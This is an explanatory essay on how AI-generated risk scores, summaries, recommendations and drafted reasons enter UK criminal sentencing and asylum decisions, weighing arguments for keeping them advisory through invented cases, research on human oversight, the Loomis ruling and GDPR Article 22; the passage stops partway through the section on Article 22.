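# AI drafts in criminal sentencing and asylum decisions: why they are kept advisory and what oversight of them requires

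## What a machine draft is and where it enters sentencing and asylum

Officials now use software when they sentence offenders and when they decide whether to grant asylum to people who fear persecution in their own country. Older programs produce a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Newer programs produce machine drafts, which are text for use in a decision. A draft may be a summary, a list of issues, a proposed outcome or full reasons. The rules generally keep such output advisory, which means that a human decision-maker must assess it and may reject it. How much this protects people depends on when the output arrives and who reads it.

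Courts already use generative AI, software that composes new text. In October 2025 the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, asked its network of member states whether their courts used it. Of the 33 that answered, 46 per cent said they did, according to CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025). They mostly mentioned summaries and editorial help, and none mentioned estimates of legal outcomes. Some courts outside Europe have gone further. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes Chinese systems that generate draft judgments and Brazilian courts that build their own generative tools.

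Procedures differ between countries. Those of England and Wales for sentencing, and of the United Kingdom for asylum, show the main points of entry.

### From conviction to sentence

After a guilty plea or verdict, the court may ask the Probation Service for a pre-sentence report, which analyses the offence, describes the offender's circumstances, assesses risk and proposes a sentence. Courts should obtain one for an adult unless they consider it unnecessary. Robinson and Wolcke (2025), in *Pre-Sentence Reports*, point out that this exception leaves courts wide discretion. Probation staff produced about 99,000 reports in 2024. A full written report usually takes around 15 working days, but an officer can prepare an oral one in as little as an hour.

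HMPPS's *Probation Court Services Policy Framework* (2026), the rulebook of the prison and probation service, requires report writers at this stage to calculate two scores that predict reoffending for every report, whatever its format. Writers treat the scores as "a starting point", then consider what raises or lowers the person's risk and how immediate the danger is before assigning one of four levels of risk of serious harm. They must also use a tool called the Effective Proposal Framework when deciding which sentence to propose.

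The probation service's current assessment system, OASys, uses conventional statistics and contains no AI (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, 2026). The service plans to replace it during 2026 with a system that could include AI. Generative software is used earlier, at the interview with the defendant. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* describes a pilot in which software turns recorded interviews into draft notes, which the officer reviews and uses as one of several sources for the report. Officers may soon also receive machine-written text from outside the service, because a government-commissioned review of the criminal courts has recommended that police and prosecutors use AI to summarise case files. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues observe that this could affect how much information the officer has when writing the report.

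At the hearing the advocates make their submissions, and the judge or magistrates pass sentence and give reasons. The report does not bind them. The Sentencing Council, which writes the guidelines that courts follow, says that reports "are not an indication of sentence". Robinson and Wolcke cite figures showing that in the year to March 2025 courts accepted 88 per cent of proposals for immediate custody and 47 per cent of proposals for community orders. They caution that a high rate of agreement may show only that report writers are good at anticipating what the court would have done anyway. This caution applies equally to machine proposals.

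Software could also help with research before the hearing or draft the judge's reasons after it. If an offender appeals, the appeal court will look to those reasons to see what the judge took into account. In June 2026 the government announced AI assistants for legal professionals in Crown Court cases, subject to trials (Computer Weekly, *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*).

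### From asylum claim to appeal

An asylum claim depends mainly on what the claimant says. After registration, a Home Office interviewer conducts the substantive interview, asking in detail why the person fears return. This is sometimes split into several shorter interviews, according to the charity Right to Remain (2024). The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* notes that a lawyer may attend, but only to make sure the client can take part properly, not to argue the case. Freedom from Torture's *Beyond Belief* (2023) quotes the Home Office describing this testimony as "usually the most important evidence, often the only substantive evidence".

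The caseworker, the official who makes the first decision, then compares the claimant's account with what the government knows about the country concerned. The Home Office's *Asylum interviews* (2025) requires staff to refer to the department's country policy and information notes. The caseworker then makes a decision and gives written reasons for it. The Home Office's *Drafting, implementing and serving asylum decisions* says the reasons are recorded so that the people affected can challenge the outcome and so that there is an auditable account of how the department reached it.

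Software can summarise the interview transcript, search and summarise the country notes, propose a grant or refusal, and write the decision letter. The Home Office has piloted tools for the first two tasks. A refused claimant can usually appeal to the Immigration and Asylum Chamber of the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge hears the evidence and decides the claim afresh. The Ministry of Justice lists a transcription tool, now used across the chamber, that turns evidence, arguments and oral decisions into structured notes. At both levels, a wrong decision risks refoulement, the return of a person to a country where they face persecution or serious harm.

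### The caseworker and the judge

A caseworker belongs to the executive, the branch of government that carries out policy. Lenegan (2026), in *Number of staff and nature of the first instance authority*, counts 2,028 asylum caseworking staff in the Home Secretary's department at the end of 2025. She also reports that the minister cannot interfere in individual decisions. Caseworkers still follow the department's instructions and use its country notes, and this is not improper.

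A judge must be independent of the executive, which in an asylum appeal is also the opposing party. The same draft therefore raises different problems for a caseworker and a judge. A ministry may standardise how its own staff write refusals, but if it gave a judge a template for dismissing appeals, one party would be helping to write the judgment. In sentencing, the probation officer who writes a pre-sentence report also works for the executive, but a court considers the report before it passes sentence. In asylum, the caseworker's decision takes effect unless someone challenges it, so independent scrutiny may come late or never.

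The UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill*, which has passed from the Commons to the Lords, would change this arrangement by creating an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority. According to Berry (2026), *The proposed 'Independent Immigration Appeals Authority'*, the new body would hear appeals on protection, human rights and other matters, with a further right of appeal to the Upper Tribunal. The Home Office's *New independent appeals body to speed up removals* reports more than 150,000 waiting appeals and an average clearance time of 61 weeks. The Home Office promises independently appointed adjudicators, "much like a magistrate", with hearings from late 2027.

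Critics doubt that the body would be independent. The International Bar Association's *Immigration* reports rule-of-law concerns about placing it within the Home Office, and Berry argues that legally qualified people should go on deciding these appeals. Berry's point is especially relevant to machine drafts, because an adjudicator without legal training would arguably find it harder to spot a legal error in a well-written draft.

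### Four outputs in two invented cases

Four kinds of output appear in both sentencing and asylum: risk scores, recommended outcomes, summaries of evidence and drafted reasons. Ferrari and colleagues distinguish predictive AI, which finds patterns in past data to classify or forecast, from generative AI. Predictive AI produces the scores, generative AI produces the summaries and reasons, and either can produce a recommended outcome.

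Suppose Daniel, who is 23 and has four earlier convictions, pleads guilty to a burglary. In his probation interview, he says he has moved out of the flat he shared with his accomplice and is now the only carer for his disabled mother.

A *risk score* for Daniel draws on recorded facts such as his age and criminal history. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, write the machine's prediction as f(X), where X is those recorded facts and f is the rule that turns them into a prediction. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is information the tool never receives, such as the move out of the flat, and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or Daniel's manner in the dock. So the judge has more information than the tool but is also more open to distraction.

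The raw result is a probability, say 64 per cent, and somebody has to decide where "high" begins. Daniel is high risk if the line is at 60 but not if it is at 70. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat that choice as a question of values that data cannot settle. The forecasts are moderately good at best. One review they cite covered six American pretrial tools, including COMPAS, the commercial score at issue in the Wisconsin sentencing case *State v. Loomis*. It found values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking.

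A *recommended outcome* goes further and specifies the sentence, such as 14 months in prison. The judge may then ask whether anything is wrong with 14 months, which is easier than deciding what sentence Daniel deserves.

A *summary of evidence* proposes no outcome, but it can decide the case by leaving something out. Suppose the draft interview notes cover the burglary, Daniel's record and his change of address but omit his mother, who depends on him. If the officer does not add her, the report will omit her too, and the judge may never consider how sending Daniel to prison would affect her. HMPPS requires report writers to address that effect, but the officer can do so only if the notes mention her or the officer remembers her.

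*Drafted reasons* present a result as already justified. If Daniel has dependants and the draft wrongly states that he has none, the error appears as a ground for the sentence in what reads like a finished judgment. A judge who decides first and then asks software to write up the decision can check the text against their own view, but a judge who reads the draft first has in effect received a recommendation with an argument attached.

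In the asylum case, Mariam tells her interviewer that police detained her twice after demonstrations and released her without charge. Much later in the interview, she adds that officers came to her sister's house with a photograph three weeks after the second release and asked where Mariam was. Every sentence in the summary is true, and it reports both detentions and the release, but it omits the visit. Refugee status depends on the danger a person would face on return, so the visit may be the most important part of her account. A caseworker who relies on the summary could reasonably conclude that the police had lost interest in her, and refuse the claim.

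The other outputs could push the same way. Asylum has no real counterpart to a reoffending score. The nearest would be a ranking of claims by how often similar ones succeed, and that would contain nothing about the sister's house. A recommendation to refuse would fit the summary, as would a letter citing country notes to explain why the authorities do not pursue people they release without charge. If Mariam appeals, a judge could read the full transcript and hear her in person, but somebody would still have to notice the gap.

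### How a language model writes, and what it gets wrong

Most machine drafts come from a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text. The model calculates how probable each possible next fragment of text is, given the words so far, then selects one, adds it and repeats the calculation. Developers can include the case file in the model's input and train it to keep to the file, and this helps. But the model still generates likely continuations without separately checking them against the world, so a false date can read as smoothly as the true one.

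Such errors are usually called hallucinations, which CEPEJ defines as output not faithfully supported by the input or by reference knowledge. A hallucination may contradict the source, as in a summary where the police charge Mariam, or add to it, as in one that includes a third detention. CEPEJ considers hallucinations inevitable with current technology, or at best possible to mitigate.

This definition does not cover omissions. A careful caseworker could check each sentence of Mariam's summary against the transcript and find no mistake. To discover the missing visit, the caseworker would have to read the transcript looking for what the summary left out, which is most of the work the summary was meant to save.

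### Words for how people respond to machine output

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues attribute it to the assumption that the system is more accurate or objective than human judgement, and suggest that heavy workloads could make it worse. Daniel's officer would show this bias if she remembered something about a mother but assumed that the notes would have mentioned it if it were important.

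*Anchoring* is the tendency of a number or proposal seen first to pull a later judgment toward it. It doesn't depend on trust in machines, and a prosecutor's figure can have the same effect. A judge who thinks poorly of the software may reject its proposed sentence of 14 months and impose 12, when she would have imposed 8 without seeing the figure.

*Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong output in a case that the person would have judged correctly alone. To identify it, an observer needs to know both the correct answer and what the official would have decided without help. Counting how often officials agree with a tool is not enough, since they may agree because the tool is right or because they would have made the same mistake unaided. Predictions of reoffending can be checked later, though only for people who were free to reoffend. No later event shows whether a sentence was the right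 length.

An *override* is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. It shows that someone disagreed with the machine, but not whether they were right to. The judge who departs from Daniel's score, for example, may be responding to his new address or to his manner in the dock. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that probation staff may feel constrained from overriding the tool in high-risk cases, where doing so could expose them to organisational or reputational risk.

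A *human in the loop* is a person who must act before a machine output takes effect, however much or little that person reads. Mariam's caseworker is in the loop despite having seen only the summary before signing the refusal.

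## Arguments for and against leaving the decision to a person

Mariam's caseworker followed a rule that a person must decide, but the rule did not help Mariam. Whether such a rule is worth having depends on what the person is supposed to add. Defenders of the rule give several answers, some much stronger than others.

### The individual case and the right to be heard

One argument for leaving the decision to a person is that the state owes people a sentence or an asylum decision that responds to their circumstances. On this view, software falls short because it applies a fixed rule to its inputs and cannot recognise when a case is unlike those its developers had in mind.

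Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, connects this argument to a conflict throughout front-line public work. Judges, social workers and other officials who apply policy to individuals must treat everyone alike, which favours fixed rules, but they must also respond to each case, which requires discretion. Stricter rules leave less room for discretion. Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. He also notes doubts about giving people a general right to a human decision.

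The premise about fixed inputs fits risk scores better than machine drafts. Daniel's score doesn't reflect his change of address because the tool has no input for it. A language model processes all the text in the file, including the officers' visit to Mariam's sister, and another draft of the summary might well have mentioned that visit. The claim about being heard still holds. A hearing lets people answer the doubts of whoever will decide, and perhaps change that person's mind. Mariam loses that chance if the caseworker forms a view from a summary, even if the summary is good.

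Some defenders of the restriction also appeal to how people feel about machine decisions. Green cites studies in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. But Ferrari and colleagues cite a survey in which Black participants gave courts that used AI higher ratings for legitimacy and procedural justice than White and Hispanic participants did. They suggest that people from historically marginalised groups may see AI as a way to reduce judges' bias. People who expect a judge to be biased have less reason to see human judgment as a safeguard.

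### Reasons, and the work of writing them

Written reasons are supposed to show that somebody considered the case. In *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, Oldfather (2008) identifies three functions of a judgment: disciplining the judge's thinking, recording the law for later cases, and assuring the parties and the public that the result is not arbitrary.

One argument for having officials write their own reasons is that the reasons assure the losing party that someone considered the case. A judgment that dealt with the facts and arguments used to be evidence of this, because someone had to think about them to write it. Software can produce such a judgment when nobody has thought about the case at all, so once officials sign machine-written reasons, the losing party can no longer treat the reasons as evidence that anyone did.

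Even before software existed, written reasons were imperfect evidence of how a judge had reached a decision. Oldfather describes how a judge may publish plausible reasons that differ from the ones that mattered. Law clerks draft many American judgments, and some judges have signed text that one of the parties wrote. Still, the clerk or the party's lawyer had at least read the file. For some fact-heavy decisions, Oldfather would replace full reasons with something like a checklist of the factors the judge considered. A language model could now fill in such a checklist in seconds, so a completed one would prove very little without other evidence of what the judge read.

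Oldfather's main interest is in what writing does to the writer. American judges say of some decisions that "it won't write", meaning that a result which seemed right turns out to be indefensible once they try to set down the reasons. The argument against ready drafts runs as follows:

1. Some wrong decisions look sound until the judge tries to justify them on paper.
2. The judge discovers the problem by doing the writing.
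3. A ready draft spares the judge the writing.
4. A ready draft therefore removes a check on wrong decisions.

Oldfather explains the second premise with the work of two psychologists, Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia. They distinguish knowledge telling, in which writers put down what they already think, from knowledge transforming, in which trying to say something clearly makes writers re-examine what they believe. A writer trying to define a key term, for example, might find that she has no clear idea what she means by it and have to rethink the whole point. A judge who has to explain why Daniel should go to prison for 14 months will probably have to write something about his family, and may then realise that she does not know who depends on him.

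Experiments offer mixed evidence on whether writing out one's reasoning improves judgment. Winston Sieck and Frank Yates found in three experiments that people who wrote out their thoughts were less influenced by how a problem was worded. This is relevant because a judge who starts from a machine draft sees the problem in the draft's wording. In other experiments, putting thoughts into words made people worse at recognising faces, and having to justify in writing which stories resembled each other made people rely more on superficial similarities. Putting a judgment into words seems to draw attention to whatever is easiest to express.

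Oldfather concludes that writing makes no difference to easy decisions, improves those that proceed by logical steps, and may harm those that depend on many facts that are hard to describe. He suggests that judging credibility and exercising discretion may belong to the last group, which would then include much of asylum and sentencing. This is a serious but tentative qualification to the argument. He calls the research on written justification "exceptionally thin", and the experiments he relies on used problems with a known right answer.

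Another reason to make judges write is that they cannot be sure beforehand which cases are easy. Oldfather points out that trying to write the reasons tests a judge's first impression of a case. Courts are likely to want machine drafts most for cases that look routine, and nobody would then test whether those cases are as easy as they look.

One reply to the third premise is that judges will edit the draft. Most federal judges in the United States already edit their clerks' work. Oldfather suspects that editing does not discipline thought as writing does, though he leaves the question open. In Marquette Today's *In search of humbler and wiser judgments* (2025), he describes written justification as one of two mechanisms that make judges grapple with a case, and thinks both have weakened. When a clerk writes the draft, there is still a check, because the clerk can tell the judge that the result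 cannot be justified. If a caseworker tells a language model to justify refusing Mariam's claim, it will usually produce a justification.

Writing is not essential to judging. English judges have long given their reasons aloud and largely without preparation, as Oldfather notes. But a judge who explains Daniel's sentence this way still has to choose the words, unlike one who reads out an AI draft.

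### Who answers for the decision, and who can contest it

The law gives courts the power to sentence and gives officials in the Home Secretary's department the power to decide asylum claims. The people who make these decisions are accountable for them. A higher court or tribunal can overturn their decisions, and they can lose their posts for misconduct. The argument is that they must not pass their power on to software, because it holds no office and cannot be penalised.

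The rule against delegating a decision is hard to dispute, but it is difficult to say when someone has passed the power on. Oldfather quotes William Rehnquist, then Chief Justice of the United States, who conceded that the line between receiving help from clerks and merely supervising them "may be a hazy one". If writing the reasons can change the result, a judge who leaves the writing to someone else has given away part of the decision, whoever signs it. The rule clearly forbids letting a machine pass sentence, but it is much less clear how it applies to a judge who reads a complete draft and changes two words.

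A separate objection is that people can challenge a decision only if they know what produced it. Green notes that people subject to automated decisions often receive no notice and have no meaningful way to inspect or contest the result. On this view, an output that the affected person cannot examine should not count against them.

Disclosure could remove much of this opacity. The company that sells COMPAS publishes little about how the score works, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a simple weighted sum. Most risk tools in use are conventional statistical models of this kind. A legislature or court could require the seller to disclose the weights, and Daniel's lawyer could then work out which facts had raised his score.

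A language model's output is harder to explain, because nobody could readily trace why the summary left out the visit to Mariam's sister. But Mariam can do without that explanation if she knows the caseworker relied on a summary and can compare it with the transcript. The objection is therefore mostly a case for disclosure, and it becomes a case for a ban when an authority cannot or will not disclose what it used. Human minds are opaque too, and the law deals with that by requiring reasons and allowing appeals.

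### Errors that nobody can undo

If the Home Office returns Mariam and the police detain her again, no later ruling can repair the harm. Daniel may win his appeal only after serving most of his sentence. Supporters of human decision-making argue from such cases that grave and irreversible decisions need an additional safeguard, and that a human should decide because a human decision-maker provides one.

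The second premise is a factual claim that could be false. A person who reviews machine output may catch its errors, miss them or introduce new ones. The argument therefore supports whichever arrangement makes the fewest irreversible errors, which might not be the one where a person decides.

The argument from irreversible harm also applies differently to the two possible mistakes in asylum. A wrong refusal can lead to refoulement, the return of a person to a country where they face persecution, while a wrong grant cannot. The argument alone therefore gives no reason to forbid a machine that could grant claims but never refuse them, although governments would have other objections. Mistakes in sentencing do not divide as neatly, because an offender released too early may do irreversible harm to somebody else.

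### How much human decisions vary

The best-known evidence against leaving decisions to people comes from the American asylum system. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, along with decisions from two levels of appeal. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. In one regional asylum office, the share of Chinese claims that each officer granted ranged from zero to 68 per cent. For three-fifths of the officers there, the grant rate for Chinese applicants differed from the office's average by more than 50 per cent of that average.

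Clerks assign these cases at random, so across large numbers of cases from the same country, one judge is unlikely to have received far stronger claims than another. Later figures suggest that the problem persisted. Human Rights First's *USCIS Records Reveal Systemic Disparities in Asylum Decisions* reports that in the 2020 financial year the New York asylum office granted 11 per cent of Venezuelan claims, against a national average of 30 per cent. Comparisons between regions are weaker evidence, because the applicants may differ and some of the numbers are small. Houston's grant rate of zero for Nicaraguans, for example, is based on 14 decisions. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *For immigrants seeking asylum in Minnesota, success depends partly on which judge* (2024) describes the same dependence on individual judges in that state.

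The argument for giving software more influence over the result is that it applies the same rule every time. Similar cases should have similar outcomes, and under human judges they often do not.

The figures establish the second of these claims beyond reasonable doubt for the courts and offices in the American study, but they do not show which judge was right. A tool that copied the Miami judge with the 5 per cent grant rate would be consistent but might send many refugees back to danger. One trained on everyone's past decisions would learn some average of them, which could also be wrong.

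A risk score treats identical inputs identically, but a language model can produce different summaries of the same file, one with the visit to Mariam's sister and one without, unless the developers set it up to prevent this. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Green cites research in which algorithms predicted better than officials, including a simulation of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, but he also lists deployed tools with high error rates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons between humans and machines give mixed results. Those comparisons concern reoffending and missed court dates, not asylum.

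Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors propose better training and stronger, more independent appeals. They decline to recommend quotas for grant rates, and do not conclude that officials should have less discretion. They found that applicants' chances varied greatly with the quality of their lawyers and with the judge's sex and previous career. These are correlations, but the one with legal representation suggests that better representation could be a remedy that does not involve the judge.

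### Delay, and Vos on machine justice

One argument against requiring human decisions is that people work more slowly than machines, and the delay harms applicants and defendants. An asylum applicant who will eventually win spends the wait without secure status, and a defendant may spend it in custody. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* puts the backlog of British asylum appeals at 104,400, nearly double the number a year earlier. Ferrari and colleagues describe judges who repeatedly write almost identical judgments, and cite a claim by IBM, which sells AI systems, that such systems have cut processing time by more than half.

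Sir Geoffrey Vos is Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. In *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, a speech at the Old Bailey on 4 February, Vos (2026) told his audience to assume that AI would eventually decide cases at least as reliably as humans, and far more cheaply and quickly. He thought people would probably want machines to settle their minor disputes once they understood the savings in time and money. He cited eBay, which claims to resolve 60 million disputes a year and promises an answer within 48 hours.

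Vos said humans must be "front and centre" of final decisions that affect people's lives, because judges are the last resort for anyone who wants a wrong put right. He regarded a final decision by another human as a fundamental right, unless the person had accepted some other method in advance. He also doubted whether a machine, however reliable, could be "an independent and impartial tribunal" under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Eastern Eye mentions only his remark that people might prefer machines, which makes him sound more enthusiastic about them than he was.

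Daniel's sentence and the outcome of Mariam's claim both fall on the human side of that line, which seems to leave them with machine advice and a human decision. Vos called this arrangement a "half-way house" and objected that people would need time and money to check the machine's advice. This is the main weakness in the argument from delay as it applies to machine drafts. Checking Mariam's summary for omissions would use up most of the time it saved. Without that check, her claim moves faster, but some refusals made this way will come back as appeals.

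Another option is to let a machine decide only when the parties consent, which Vos has raised several times. In a speech on 30 April 2026, reported by Local Government Lawyer, he predicted that courts would at first use programs that decide cases only with the parties' agreement, but that acceptance would "rapidly become automatic". *UK judge says AI will decide cases* (Sinha, 2026) reports that in August he told an audience in Sydney that lawyers and judges must resist autonomous machine decisions unless the parties give fully informed consent. These positions are hard to reconcile, because consent that people give automatically protects them very little. Someone in Mariam's position might agree to a machine decision only to avoid waiting more than a year for a judge.

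Vos is more optimistic than CEPEJ about reliability and expects hallucinations to disappear soon. Even if he is right, his case for human judges still holds, because it rests on what people are owed and will accept. In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2025), he had already suggested considering whether to amend the Convention to protect human rights as machines become more capable.

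### When a human check makes a bad tool acceptable

Green rejects a premise that most people on both sides share, namely that a person who reviews a machine's output provides some protection. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight were guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of American risk tool. By human oversight he means a person's judgement at the moment when the algorithm produces a particular prediction, such as a judge's choice whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant. His argument has three steps:

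1. The policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. Most of the research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that the policies describe.
3. The condition therefore makes flawed algorithms acceptable without correcting their flaws.

He adds that if the Home Office buys a poor summarising tool and Mariam is returned to danger, the obvious person to blame is the caseworker who signed the refusal. The company that made the tool and the managers who bought it can say that a human took the decision.

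Green would still allow governments to use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human check works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. In his view, governments should not use a tool that violates fundamental rights, does not suit the task or cannot be trusted, whoever supervises it.

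Some later work treats human oversight as a problem of conditions, which suggests an answer to Green's second step. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- *causal power*: the overseer can change what happens;
- *epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation and the system;
- *self-control*: the overseer can act deliberately;
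- *fitting intentions*: the overseer is willing to make the effort the role requires.

Mariam's caseworker had the power to reject the draft and may have fully intended to decide fairly. But the caseworker had not read the transcript and so lacked epistemic access. On this account, the remedy is to supply what is missing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds advice from research on job design, suggesting for example that motivating and satisfying work makes proper intentions more likely.

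This answer is useful but incomplete. It describes what a good overseer would need, but Green objects that governments rarely show that their overseers have it. Heavy caseloads could leave several of these conditions unmet at once.

Evidence from criminal courts also complicates Green's position. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges frequently override risk tools, and that the tools have so far had modest effects at most. Judges who often override the tools are clearly not approving scores automatically, but there is little evidence on when their overrides improve decisions.

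Green's remedy also has a gap. A public review might establish that a summarising tool leaves out something important in 2 per cent of cases, but only someone who reads Mariam's file can discover whether hers is one of them. Green is right that the agency should have to prove its staff can find such omissions before it relies on them to do so.

### What each argument rules out

The arguments differ in how much machine involvement they forbid, and in what would happen to them if the tools improved.

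| Argument | What it rules out | If tools become more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual assessment and hearing | A machine decision, or a human one that rests only on a machine summary | The worry about missed facts weakens; the claim to a hearing remains |
| Reasons as proof | Machine-written reasons as evidence that someone considered the case | No change |
| Writing as reasoning | A full draft that arrives before the judge has tried to state reasons | Weakens, since writing would have fewer errors to catch |
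| Accountability and delegation | A decisive role | No change |
| Opacity | Any role that the affected person cannot discover and examine | Little change |
| Irreversible error | The arrangement that makes more irreversible errors | Weakens, and could reverse |
| Green's critique | Any role for an unfit tool, and reliance on an untested human check | Weakens only where inaccuracy was the problem |

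None of these arguments rules out every use of software. All of them allow a program that transcribes Mariam's interview, or finds the country notes her caseworker needs, if it works well and she can see what it produced. Green's critique comes closest to ruling out all software, but it applies to one tool at a time. The two arguments about reasons cover more than the ban on machine decisions does, because they count against drafted reasons even when a judge is free to reject them.

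Greater accuracy would strengthen the argument from delay and, if the tools were also consistent, the argument from variation. It would cause the most trouble for the argument from irreversible error. If a tool became clearly better than caseworkers at recognising who would be in danger on return, caseworkers who overrode it without knowing something it had missed would, on average, send more people back to persecution. Anyone who still wanted a person to decide would have to rely on the claims to a hearing and to an accountable decision-maker, and explain why these justified the additional errors.

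## How law and judicial guidance define an advisory role

Legislators and courts that leave a decision to a person also have to define what that person may do with the machine's output. Most use a short formula. In Wisconsin, a risk score may not be "determinative". Under European data protection law, a decision may not be "based solely" on automated processing. Guidance for judges often includes the stricter expectation that they do their own reasoning. A hurried official could satisfy one of these standards and still violate another.

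### The Loomis case

The "determinative" formula comes from the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors alleged that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three on terms that let the judge consider them. The two offences carried a maximum of seventeen and a half years in prison.

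The judge ordered a presentence report, which included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor cited them anyway as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge then refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment.

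Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to due process. The company that sells COMPAS treats its method as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the score described a group of similar offenders rather than him, and that it took his gender into account.

The Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It pointed out that Loomis had seen his scores and could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with them. He could correct a wrong answer, but he could not find out how much each answer counted. On gender, the court reasoned that a tool ignoring the different reoffending rates of men and women would misclassify both.

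The court took the objection about group data more seriously. It accepted that a sentence might not be properly individual if the score were the determinative factor. But it held that a judge who considered the score along with other evidence would simply have more information. It allowed judges to use COMPAS as one relevant factor in three kinds of decision:

- whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison;
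- whether an offender can be supervised safely and effectively in the community;
- what conditions to attach to probation or supervision.

Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in decisions about community supervision. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

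These limits are hard to apply together. A judge who decides that an offender cannot live safely in the community has usually also decided to imprison them. Loomis's judge made both decisions at once by refusing probation. The limit on severity is clearer, and the court gave a good reason for it. A sentence is also meant to punish and deter, while COMPAS measures only treatment needs and the risk of reoffending.

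The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry written warnings. They tell the judge that:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment;
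- its makers developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected these warnings to help judges give the score its proper weight, a prediction that researchers have since tested by experiment.

### "Exactly the same" sentence

When Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, the judge who had sentenced him said that the COMPAS score had only reinforced what the other factors suggested, and that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this, concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight, and upheld the sentence. Loomis's lawyer had made this easier by conceding that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

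The judge's assurance that the risk scores did not change Loomis's sentence is weak evidence. The judge gave it while defending a decision already made, and at the original hearing had listed the risk assessment among the reasons for refusing probation. Anchoring can also affect people who sincerely believe they ignored a score. Nobody could test the claim, because no judge had sentenced Loomis without seeing his scores. It may well be true, since Loomis had a long record and the crime was serious.

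The word "determinative" is also ambiguous. It can describe a factor that is enough to settle the matter alone, or one without which the result would have been different. Suppose Daniel's judge is torn between prison and a community order, and chooses prison because of a high risk score. The score did not settle the matter alone, since the burglary and his record had already brought him close to prison, but without it he would have received a community order.

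The requirement to name other supporting factors addresses only the first meaning. Daniel's judge could easily meet that requirement by citing the burglary and the four earlier convictions. The assurance that the sentence would have been the same addresses the second meaning. The Supreme Court relied on both without separating them.

The court's rule makes most sense if it allows a score to change the result in a close case but not to determine the decision by itself. The court cannot have meant to forbid every score that makes a difference, because a judge would have no reason to consider a factor that could never change the result, and the court clearly expected low scores to keep some people out of prison. This rule is reasonable, but it protects defendants less than the judge's assurance to Loomis might suggest.

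The judge's assurance that the sentence would have been the same without the COMPAS score also leaves open what would have happened if the score had been low. If low scores on all three bars would have made the judge reconsider probation, then COMPAS had some influence over the outcome, even if removing it would have changed nothing.

Two members of the court wrote separately about these difficulties. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack clarified that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, because the majority had used the words interchangeably. She did not explain how anyone could tell the two apart in a judge's reasoning. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record, which is easier to check. She added that the court itself had not understood COMPAS. The justices had refused to accept a brief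 from the company that made it, then repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and received few answers.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

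The conditions are stricter where the decision is based on sensitive data, which includes political opinions, religious beliefs and ethnic origin. Most asylum claims depend on this kind of information. The GDPR does not cover criminal courts when they process data to punish offences, so Article 22 is more relevant to Mariam's asylum claim than to Daniel's sentence. However, a companion directive on law enforcement also restricts fully automated decisions.

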